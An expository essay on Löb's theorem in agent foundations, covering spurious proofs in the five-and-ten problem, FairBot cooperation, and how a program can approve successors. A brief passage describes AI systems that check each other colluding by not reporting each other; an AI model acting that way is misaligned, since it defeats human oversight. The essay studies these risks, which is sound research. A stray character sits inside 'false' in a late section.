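### Having a proof and knowing that one exists

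An agent can still use proofs. If the budget program receives a complete proof of φ in its own theory, it can check every line and accept φ, and it can do the same with any other proof. But it cannot prove in advance that every statement provable in that theory is true. Even for a single statement φ, it can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes how being unable to infer a statement from its provability can stop a machine from acting. Suppose the trustees let the budget program adopt a payment plan only after it has proved the sentence φ, "this plan never overdraws the account". The program asks an assistant that reasons in the same theory to look for a proof, and the assistant reports that it has found one. From the report, the program can conclude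 □φ, which means that φ is provable, but not φ itself. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already infer that the check will succeed. The same difficulty arises when an agent has to approve a successor that will act on its own proofs.

The problem can occur without an assistant. The program might find a short proof that φ is provable, even though every proof of φ is too long for a computer to write out. It has then proved that a proof exists but still may not adopt the plan.

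The trustees could solve both problems by letting the program act on □φ as well as on φ. Weaver shows that this rule is still too narrow, because the program might prove "φ or □φ" without proving either half. Either half would justify the plan, but the rule does not let the program act on a proof of the combination.

If the trustees then tell the program to ignore every □ when it compares a theorem with the rule, this can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that if its own consistency is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable. Without the two uses of "provable", this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

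### Goodstein sequences

Similarly, a formal system may be able to prove every case of a general statement but not the statement itself. The sequences that Reuben Goodstein described in 1944 are a well-known example.

A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The second step writes the result with powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1. Later steps continue in the same way, raising the base by 1 each time. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the first step gives 3 + 1 = 4 and subtracts 1 to get 3 again. The full sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

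The number 4 can be written as 2². Replacing each 2 with a 3 gives 3³ = 27, and subtracting 1 gives 26. The sequence continues 41, 60, 83, 109. It eventually falls to 0, but the number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. His proof uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal is ω. At each step, he replaces the current base with ω, so 4 becomes ω^ω and 26 becomes 2ω² + 2ω + 2 (in informal notation). Changing the base from 2 to 3 does not affect this ordinal, because ω replaces both, but subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the original sequence must reach 0.

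Let G(n) mean "the Goodstein sequence that starts at n reaches 0". For any particular n, the proof of G(n) needs ordinals only up to a certain size. The argument can be carried out in Peano arithmetic up to any one such size, so Peano arithmetic proves G(n) for each particular n. It also proves that the method for constructing these proofs works for every n, so it proves "for every n, G(n) is provable". But in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it does not prove "for every n, G(n)".

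Suppose an agent reasons in Peano arithmetic and may start a computation only after proving that it will end. It can approve running the sequence from any specific number. Now someone asks it to approve a service that takes a number n from a user, searches for a proof of G(n), and then runs the sequence from n. The agent can prove that the search will always succeed but not that the run will always end, so it may not approve the service.

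A stronger theory, such as standard set theory, proves that all Goodstein sequences end, but there are other statements it cannot prove even though it proves that each of their instances is provable. Weaver gives a short proof that this holds for any consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic. Let A(g) mean "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory". If g does not code such a proof, a finite check shows this, so A(g) is provable. If g does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). This argument can be formalized in the theory, so the theory proves "for every g, A(g) is provable". If it also proved "for every g, A(g)", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

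### Should a rational reasoner be able to take this step?

It seems odd that a reasoner could know that it can prove each case and yet be unable to accept them all. In *Predicativity beyond Γ₀*, Weaver (2005) had already used this to object to the exact limit that Solomon Feferman and Kurt Schütte had each calculated on what a predicativist could prove. Predicativism is the view that mathematicians should build sets using only what they have already constructed.

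Weaver argued against any such limit. If we can show that a rational actor would accept every statement in some set, then the actor should be able to see this too. It could then accept a statement outside the set, such as the claim that the set is consistent, so the set did not contain everything the actor would accept.

Weaver considers several ways around the objection. An actor who does not believe in infinite collections may not recognise the set, or its language may be unable to express the set's consistency. Or the actor may see that each statement has a proof it would accept, but be unable to conclude that all the statements are true. Weaver finds it "difficult to imagine a plausible set of beliefs" that would prevent this step. Yet an agent confined to Peano arithmetic can see that, for each Goodstein sequence, it has a proof that the sequence reaches zero, but it cannot conclude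 that they all do.

The objection gives good reason to think that Peano arithmetic doesn't contain everything that someone who trusts it should believe. If you trust its proofs, you should also believe that it is consistent and that all Goodstein sequences end. But an agent that accepts these statements as new axioms is reasoning in a stronger theory, whose soundness it cannot prove. Feferman and Georg Kreisel studied long series of theories in which each theory has axioms stating that the earlier ones are sound.

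An agent could follow such a series automatically. But if a fixed program decides when to add an axiom, another program can list every statement the agent will ever accept. These statements and their logical consequences form a theory, and Löb's theorem applies to it. If the theory is consistent, it therefore cannot prove its own soundness schema.

In his 2013 paper, Weaver suggests a weaker form of self-trust. He adds the term "assertible" to the theory, for statements that one has a perfect rational justification for asserting. In the extended theory, every statement implies its own assertibility, but no general rule lets one infer a statement from its assertibility. To avoid contradictions, Weaver also drops the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

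The extended theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. If the trustees let the budget program adopt any plan whose safety is provably assertible, the earlier difficulties disappear. For example, the program can infer from "φ or □φ" that φ is assertible, because this follows from each half. The program still cannot prove that whatever is assertible is true. Weaver proves from outside that, if the original theory is sound, the extended theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible. The trustees can rely on that proof, but they must also assume that the original theory is sound.

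### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to make a bad choice. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, an agent can take either a $5 or a $10 note and cares only about how much money it gets. It knows its own code and the code of its universe, a program that pays out whatever amount the agent takes.

The agent decides by spending a long time searching for a proof of any sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

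One would expect the search to fail, since the $10 note is worth more. But let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0". The following argument shows that P is provable:

1. Suppose that P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P, or of another sentence in which x is greater than y, and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
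3. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, a conditional is false only if its first part is true and its second part is false. The second half of P is therefore true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the code of the agent and its universe, so the agent's theory can prove □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.

If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of P and takes the $5. The proof contains no error, and P is true. However, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is true only because the agent does not take the $10, and the proof is the reason it does not. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Letting the agent think for longer does not correct the choice, because it will never find a proof that P is false.

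The problem arises partly because this agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 when it doesn't. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for any proof of what the two notes are worth, starting with the shortest, and then takes whichever note is worth more according to that proof. This agent takes the $10, because it is easy to prove that each note pays its face value. But suppose someone rewrites the universe as a much more complicated program that pays the same amounts. The direct proof then has to cover all the added complexity, while a spurious proof can avoid it and so be shorter.

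Adding a little uncertainty often fails too. If the agent is 95% certain that it faces this problem, the spurious proof can still apply within that 95%. Uncertainty also doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It always turns left, because it expects a damaged agent to come to harm.

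Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, shows that the outcome can depend on the order in which an agent searches. For each action, his agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order until it finds one for which "if I take this action, I get this payoff" is provable. It checks provability with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts.

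If the agent's theory proves that the agent will not take a note, it also proves "if I take this note, I get x" for every x. The agent therefore records whichever payoff it tried first. Benson-Tilsen's general result implies that the agent takes the $5 note exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 note is below both $5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5 note. For example, it takes the $5 if it first tries $0 for the $10 note and $5 for the $5 note, but it takes the $10 if it first tries $10 for both.

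Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of what an agent should mean by "if I took the other action", even when the agent knows everything about its situation. They are not predicting that intelligent machines will pass up money.

### Taking any action that one proves one will not take

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published a repair that he worked out with Vladimir Nesov. It adds a rule at the start of the agent's decision procedure:

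1. If the theory proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that the theory proves will follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step, in which the agent takes any action the theory proves it does not take, "playing chicken with the universe". In the five-and-ten problem, the theory proves from the universe's code that taking the $10 yields $10. Suppose it also proved that taking the $10 yields $0. Both statements can hold only if the agent does not take the $10, so the theory would also prove that the agent does not take it. The first step would then make the agent take the $10, and the theory would have proved something false. A sound theory therefore contains no such proof, and the agent finds the correct payoffs and takes the $10.

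This agent resembles the contrary agent that defeats every predictor. If it finds a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action, so a sound theory never proves that it will not take a given action. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying because the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge.

The rule also makes the agent harder to verify. Suppose the budget program follows it, and its list of actions includes sending the entire balance to a stranger. The trustees want a proof that the program will never do this. But if the program's own theory contained such a proof, the program would send the money. The trustees would have to take the action off the list or do the proof in a stronger theory.

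The agent's first step, which is to take any action it proves it will not take, is harmless only if its theory is sound, and the agent cannot prove that it is. If the theory had a false axiom, the agent might prove that it would not take a disastrous action and then take it. Slepnev confirms, in reply to a reader, that the agent's theory cannot prove that there are no spurious payoffs.

Slepnev's version also needs a halting oracle, which no program can replace. He had earlier considered an agent that searches for proofs up to a fixed length, but nothing in the problem determines that length. Benson-Tilsen adds that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any action with probability 0, but in at least one framework this may only raise the action's probability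 to an infinitely small amount.

Despite these drawbacks, agents of this kind may have no better option. Benson-Tilsen proves that trying the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only search order that always leads to the best action. He regards this order as a form of playing chicken. His proof covers agents that search for payoffs in a known order and can settle every question of provability. He takes this result as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about the consequences of what they know.

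### Two programs that cooperate

The circular reasoning that costs the agent $5 can also help programs to cooperate. Suppose two charities can each put $1,000 into a joint appeal. Every $1,000 raises $1,500, which the charities share equally. Their gains and losses are as follows:

| | The other charity pays | The other charity does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **This charity pays** | gains $500 | loses $250 |
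| **This charity does not pay** | gains $750 | gains $0 |

Each charity does better by not paying, whatever the other does. But if neither pays, both are worse off than if both had paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, with paying called "cooperating" and not paying called "defecting".

Suppose that programs make the decisions, and that each can read the other's code. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies would then cooperate, and nobody could take advantage of them, but each would defect against a version with one extra space in its code. A program could instead run the other one to see what it does, but if both do this, neither ever finishes.

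*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the other program will cooperate with it. It is not obvious what two FairBots will do, because each one's action depends on whether the other can be proved to cooperate. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their code.

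Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both programs cooperate and "A and B" is true. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" holds. By Löb's theorem, it also proves "A and B". Both programs therefore find the proofs they need and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev.

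The two programs cooperate rather than defect because each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. If a program instead defects if and only if it can prove that the other will defect, then two copies of it both defect, by the same argument. Similarly, the agent in the five-and-ten problem took the $5 because that was the action it was written to take when it found a proof.

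FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as Peano arithmetic is sound. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they have different code, are written in different programming languages, or use different theories. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot whose theory includes the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" will cooperate with one whose theory includes the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent".

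FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would gain more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with PrudentBot and that the other program will defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

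PrudentBot looks for the second proof in a stronger theory, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because Peano arithmetic does not prove that this program cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove that the program cooperates, so proving what FairBot will do requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove this itself.

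FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that a version with a limit on proof length still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since checked results of this kind in the proof assistant Lean. It also points out that cooperation between programs can harm the people who rely on them. For example, some safety methods have one AI system check another. If each system would gain by reporting the other, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means that neither reports the other.

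## Can an agent approve a successor at least as capable as itself?

FairBot relies on a proof about a single move by a program whose code it can read. An agent that builds a successor has to rely on decisions the successor will make in situations that have not come up yet. If the successor is more capable, the agent may be unable to work out these decisions itself.

The new version of the budget program forecasts donations better than the old one. If the old version could work out every payment the new version would make, it could make those payments itself and would gain nothing from the change. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than themselves. Vingean reflection means reasoning about a smarter successor in general terms, without predicting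 its particular actions.

The usual example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations and concluded from this that it would try to win and be good at it. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* describes this belief as abstract but well justified. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that one can become more sure of who will win while becoming less sure of the next move.

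The principle needs a qualification, because the old budget program could run the new one's code on a particular pile of invoices and see what it pays. But this takes about as long as letting the new version do the work, and the old version would have to repeat it for every possible pile. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) therefore states the principle for all situations at once. An agent that could check in advance what its successor would do in every situation would already have everything the successor could offer.

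The parent's proof therefore has to use general statements such as "whatever payment the new version makes, the account stays at or above zero", rather than specific predictions such as "the new version will pay the printer on Tuesday". Arbital's rule is that the successor's inputs, internal states and outputs should appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every payment".

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the standard model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not allow for this kind of trust. Demski and Garrabrant trace the problem to the assumption of logical omniscience, which is that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent could read Deep Blue's code and know its move in every position. For this agent, knowing that a successor will choose well is the same as knowing exactly what it will choose.

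Fallenstein and Soares review work on agents that reason about their successors by formal proof, according to *New report*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their paper. They think real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

The post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gives another reason to study proofs, based on how risks accumulate. Suppose each change to an agent's code has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining its goals. After 1,000 changes, the chance that at least one has done so is about 63%. Proofs don't add a new risk at each step, because if the axioms are true, all 1,000 proofs have true conclusions. That leaves one main risk, which is that the axioms are false.

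### The Löbian obstacle

The post introduced a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff about agents that build other agents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that approves a successor of its own design, which approves its own successor, and so on without end. They called this property tiling because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

In their basic model, an agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves a goal G. For the budget program, G might be "the account never falls below zero". Call the parent A₁ and the successor A₀, and let T₁ and T₀ be the theories in which they look for proofs. Before A₁ may build A₀, it has to prove in T₁ that doing so achieves G. The natural argument goes as follows:

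1. A₀ will take some action b. (A₁ can establish this if, for example, A₀ has a default action for when its search fails.)
2. According to A₀'s code, it takes b only if T₀ proves "if A₀ takes b, then G".
3. Whatever T₀ proves is true, so if A₀ takes b, then G.
4. A₀ takes b, so G.

The argument does not mention any particular action, so it respects the Vingean principle. A₁ can prove the second step by reading the code. The third step uses T₀'s soundness schema. If T₀ and T₁ are the same theory, A₁ needs that theory to prove its own soundness schema for every sentence "if A₀ takes b, then G". By Löb's theorem, the theory could do this only if it already proved all of those sentences, and so proved that every possible action achieves G, including one that sends the whole balance to a stranger and then tries to pay the printer.

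Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. It does not depend on the successor being smarter, since A₁ also cannot use the argument to approve an exact copy of itself, or to approve leaving its own code unchanged and acting again tomorrow.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the same obstacle in a more cautious design. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A second, untrusted component may suggest a better action, but it must prove that the action is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Anyone who believes that the axioms of the agent's theory are true can see that the agent never does worse than its default. But to install a new copy of the same design, the agent has to repeat that reasoning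 inside its own theory. It can't, because there it lacks the premise that the axioms are true.

The obstacle applies only when the successor's safety depends on the truth of what the successor proves. The overdraft guarantee doesn't depend on that. If the new version keeps the line that compares each payment with the balance, the old version can prove the new one safe without assuming that either version's theory is sound. The obstacle arises when the trustees want to replace such fixed checks with general permission for the program to do whatever it can prove safe.

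Weaver suggests that one way to avoid the problem is to let the second agent look for proofs but not act, so that the first agent remains responsible for every action. For a program that modifies itself, this might mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The drawback is that the charity could never retire the old version.

### Approvals that run out

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares start with T₀, which is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. They build each later theory by adding the soundness schema of the one before it, so T₁ is T₀ plus the soundness schema of T₀. An agent that reasons in T₇ can prove that everything T₆ proves is true, so it may build a successor that reasons in T₆. That successor may build one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in T₀ and can't use this argument to approve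 further changes.

Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone the end of the line of successors. An agent could instead reason in a single theory that combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and proves the soundness of each. It could then approve a successor at any of these levels, but it has to choose one. If it chooses T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, the line can continue for another million rewrites before it ends. Extending the construction into the infinite ordinals doesn't prevent this, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends, a fact that Goodstein's proof also uses.

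Each successor is also a slightly weaker reasoner than its parent. An agent that reasons in T₇ can prove that T₆ is consistent, but its successor, which reasons in T₆, cannot. The budget program might never need such a theorem, but an agent that is supposed to improve itself loses a little reasoning ability with each successor.

### Two repairs that fail

The simplest repair is to add an axiom scheme by which a theory asserts its own soundness. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write such a theory down, but by Gödel's second theorem the result is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show what would go wrong without mentioning Gödel, in an example they call the procrastination paradox. They use an agent that wants somebody to press a button, but a budget program that has to pay the printer on some day, no matter which, has the same problem. Each morning it can pay or leave the invoice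 for tomorrow. It reasons:

"Suppose I don't pay today. Tomorrow I will run the same code, so either I will pay, or I will have proved that the printer still gets its money if I wait again. Either way the printer gets its money, so I don't have to pay today."

The program reasons like this every morning and never pays. The mistake is the step from "I will have proved that the printer gets its money" to "the printer gets its money", which is the soundness schema for the program's own theory. A program that reasons in ZFC cannot take this step, so it pays today. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle protects ZFC from the paradox, and that any way around the obstacle must also avoid the paradox.

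Another idea is to use an infinite sequence of theories with no last one. Let D₀ be Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema of D₁, let D₁ be Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema of D₂, and so on. No theory asserts its own soundness, and an agent that reasons in any one of them can approve a successor that reasons in the next. Exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition, even though the definition looks circular because each theory depends on a later one. Stiennon (2013) writes up the proof, by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

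Unfortunately, all the theories in this sequence are inconsistent:

1. If one theory in the sequence is inconsistent, so is the one before it. The earlier theory proves that the later one is inconsistent, because a machine can check the contradiction, and its soundness schema implies the opposite.
2. The schema in D₀ implies that D₁ is consistent. By step 1, all later theories are then consistent too. So D₀ proves the sentence F: "from some point on, every theory in the sequence is consistent".
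3. Every other theory in the sequence proves F in the same way, and Peano arithmetic can verify that they all do.
4. Now assume only Peano arithmetic and F. By F, some theory Dₖ is consistent. It contains Peano arithmetic and proves F, so Peano arithmetic plus F is consistent.
5. Peano arithmetic plus F has therefore proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it is inconsistent.
6. D₀ contains Peano arithmetic and proves F, so D₀ is inconsistent. The same argument works for every later theory.

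An agent that reasons in D₀ can prove anything, so it would approve every successor, including harmful ones.

### An endless sequence with a condition

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoid the contradiction by making each theory's trust in the next conditional. The condition can be one that a theory proves for every particular number but not for all numbers together. Let c(n) mean "no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". The theory Cₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and, for every sentence φ, the axiom

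if c(n), then: if Cₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.

Suppose that ZFC is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe. A machine can then confirm c(5) by checking the numbers from 0 to 5, so Peano arithmetic proves c(5). The same holds for every other number. C₅ therefore proves the soundness schema of C₆ without any condition. An agent that reasons in C₀ can approve a successor that reasons in C₁, which can approve one that reasons in C₂, and so on without end. All the theories include Peano arithmetic, so no successor reasons in a theory weaker than Peano arithmetic.

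The proof that these theories are consistent starts by assuming that ZFC is inconsistent. Let N be the first number that codes a contradiction in ZFC. The condition c(n) fails from N onwards, so the extra axioms of C_N have no effect and C_N is as reliable as Peano arithmetic. C_N₋₁ assumes that C_N is reliable. This is true, so C_N₋₁ is reliable too, and the same reasoning applies at each step back to C₀. The argument uses only ZFC and the assumption that ZFC is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, if ZFC is consistent, adding this assumption to it creates no contradiction. A contradiction in C₀ would also be a contradiction in the enlarged theory, so C₀ is consistent if ZFC is.

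But the same reasoning shows that C₀ has a false theorem. Suppose we add the axiom "ZFC is consistent" to every theory in the sequence. The condition c(n) now always holds, so each theory trusts the next unconditionally, and the argument against D₀ produces a contradiction. A theory proves the negation of any axiom that would make it inconsistent, so C₀ proves that ZFC is inconsistent, as do all the later theories. Fallenstein (2013) notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories are consistent but not sound.

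How much this matters depends on the agent's goal. A consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic never wrongly proves "no run ends in an overdraft". If some run did end in one, the record of that run would be a proof of the opposite, and the theory would be inconsistent. But a consistent theory can wrongly prove that something will eventually happen. Suppose the budget program drafts a successor that will pay the printer on the first day whose number encodes a contradiction in ZFC. The program can prove in C₀ that this day will come and the printer will be paid, but if ZFC is consistent, neither will happen.

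### Safety for κ steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other method lets parent and successor use the same theory. This theory includes a symbol, κ, that stands for a whole number the theory does not specify. An agent then only has to prove that an action is safe for the next κ steps rather than for ever.

In a simple version, the theory K consists of Peano arithmetic and, for every statement φ about κ, the axiom

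if κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

K therefore trusts its own proofs, but only after reducing the number by one. Suppose each step is a day, and the budget program wants to hand over to a new version tomorrow. Handing over moves no money, so today is safe. The new version will make a payment only if K proves that the payment keeps the account at or above zero for κ days, counting from tomorrow. The old version has to prove that the account is safe for κ days, counting from today:

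- If κ is 0, there are no days to consider.
- If κ is more than 0, the axiom tells the old version that tomorrow's payment is safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. Together with today, that makes κ days.

The old version may therefore hand over control. The new version has the same theory and rule, so it can later approve its own successor by the same argument.

K has no false theorems about ordinary numbers, whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the special axioms have no effect, so everything K proves is true. The axioms for κ = 1 rely only on K being right when κ is 0, so they are true too. The axioms for κ = 2 rely on the case κ = 1, and so on. So if K proves that an action is safe for κ days, the action is safe for any number of days, which means it is safe for ever. The trustees can draw this conclusion from outside, but the program generally cannot, because its special axioms are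 about one number κ and not about all numbers.

K also cannot prove that κ is more than 0. If it could, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if K is consistent. So the program has to act without a proof that its guarantee covers even a single day.

The method suits goals that forbid something at every step, such as never overdrawing the account. A goal such as "the printer eventually gets its money" is harder to handle, because the payment might come after day κ. The program cannot use K's axiom to put off paying, since the axiom has no effect if κ is 0. This restriction protects the program from the procrastination paradox, but may prevent it from approving a successor that would pay next week.

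### Four requirements

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted more from a full solution than an endless line of successors. They set four requirements, of which they claim that their two methods meet only the first two. In the budget program's terms:

| Requirement | Conditional sequence | κ method |
|---|---|---|
| Approve successors without end and without falling below a fixed level of reasoning | Met | Met for goals that one can check step by step |
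| Infer "for every n, φ(n)" from "for every n, φ(n) is provable" | Only for proofs in the next theory | Only if κ > 0 |
| Act on the report that another program with the same theory has proved φ | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Act on a proof that φ is provable, without having the proof of φ | Not claimed | Not claimed |

The conditional sequence does make some progress on the second requirement. Unlike Peano arithmetic, C₀ can infer "every Goodstein sequence reaches 0" from "each Goodstein sequence provably reaches 0", because it trusts C₁, which includes Peano arithmetic. An agent that reasons in C₀ could therefore approve the service that runs a Goodstein sequence from any number a user enters.

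However, C₀ has the same gap for statements provable in C₀ itself. Weaver's proof about consistent theories shows that no theory of this kind can meet the second requirement for its own proofs. The claim to have met it therefore holds only in a weaker sense, in which the proofs of one theory are assessed in another.

Weaver calls both constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor", which he thinks is probably unavoidable. That description fits the conditional theories well, since they prove something false about ordinary numbers. It fits K less well, because K is true of ordinary numbers whatever κ is.

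Weaver's own construction uses an infinite list of unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each larger than the next by exactly 1. No ordinary whole numbers fit the entire list, because they would eventually fall below 0. But whole numbers can fit any finite part of it, and a proof uses only a finite part, so the list creates no contradiction. The first agent acts if it can prove that success is assertible to degree κ₁, meaning that "it is assertible that" comes κ₁ times before the claim of success. Its successor needs only κ₂ repetitions, one fewer. The first agent trusts that whatever its successor proves is assertible, which adds the missing repetition. All the agents reason in the same theory, and since none of the numbers has a definite value, their standards are in effect the same.

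### A sequence of sound theories

In the note, Fallenstein announced a better sequence of theories that he and Paul Christiano had worked out at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Each theory proves that the next is consistent, and all of them are sound.

One can build such a sequence from a series of ordinary theories. Let P₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let Pₖ₊₁ be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "Pₖ is consistent". All of these are sound. Now let Sₙ be Peano arithmetic plus this axiom:

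if m is the first number that codes a contradiction in any of the theories S₀, S₁, S₂, …, and m > n, then Pₘ₋ₙ is consistent.

The axiom is true because every Pₖ is consistent. All the theories Sₙ are therefore sound, and no such m exists. Sₙ itself cannot rule m out, but it can prove in either case that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent:

- If there is no such m, then none of the theories contains a contradiction, and Sₙ₊₁ is one of them.
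- If there is such an m, then Sₙ can check the numbers up to n one by one, so it knows that m > n. By its axiom, Pₘ₋ₙ is consistent. Pₘ₋ₙ can verify which number m is. It also has the axiom "Pₘ₋ₙ₋₁ is consistent", unless m is n + 1, in which case the special axiom of Sₙ₊₁ has no effect. Either way, Pₘ₋ₙ proves everything that Sₙ₊₁ proves, so Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If Sₙ proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can accept any proof in Sₙ₊₁ that something never happens. For example, if Sₙ₊₁ proves "no run ends in an overdraft", then Sₙ can infer that this is true, since a counterexample would make Sₙ₊₁ inconsistent. In their 2014 paper, Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of theories with this kind of trust. It covers every claim of the form "for all numbers ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where ψ(ℓ) is a statement that a computer can check for each ℓ, such as "up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world". An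 agent that uses these theories can justify rewriting itself indefinitely, and it has no false beliefs about ZFC.

They also show that the restriction excludes less than it seems to. Suppose an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 every day, and the rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten days, all later rewards can add at most 1/1024. The claim "this action is at least as good as the default" compares two infinite sums, but one can restate it as a claim about every pair of finite periods: the action's total over the first, plus the most it could still earn, is at least the default's total over the second. If a computer can calculate the rewards, it can check each case, so the agent can trust its successor's proofs of such claims.

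This kind of sequence cannot be extended to full trust. Suppose that a program could list an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which trusted the next even about claims that something will eventually happen. Suppose also that today's budget program uses the first theory, tomorrow's uses the second, and so on. Today's program can prove that tomorrow's will either pay the printer or have a proof, in the second theory, that the printer eventually gets paid. Because the first theory trusts the second about such claims, today's program concludes that the printer will be paid either way, and it leaves the invoice. Every later program does the same, so the printer is never paid. The first theory has therefore proved a間false claim, which contradicts the assumption that it was sound. The false theorem in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's conditional sequence was therefore unavoidable, because each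 theory in that sequence trusts the next about everything.

Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from the theorem that no program can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. 2-consistency is stronger than consistency but weaker than full soundness. They ask whether such a sequence can exist if no program can list it, and find that the answer depends partly on how one defines the sequence. An agent could not follow a sequence that no program can list, because it has to compute which theory its successor should use.

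### Changing the logic

One can also change the logic that describes an agent's knowledge and beliefs, instead of weakening what the agent trusts. The proof of Löb's theorem needs self-referential sentences and three facts about provability. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that many standard logics of knowledge and belief include the same three facts as rules. In these logics, an agent knows or believes whatever it can derive, combines its beliefs correctly, and believes that it believes them.

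The logics usually add a rule such as "whatever the agent knows is true" or "the agent never believes a contradiction". This is harmless unless sentences can refer to themselves, in which case Löb's theorem applies and the agent ends up believing everything. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* describes two alternative logics that avoid this result, and argues that they still give a reasonable account of human-like knowledge and belief.

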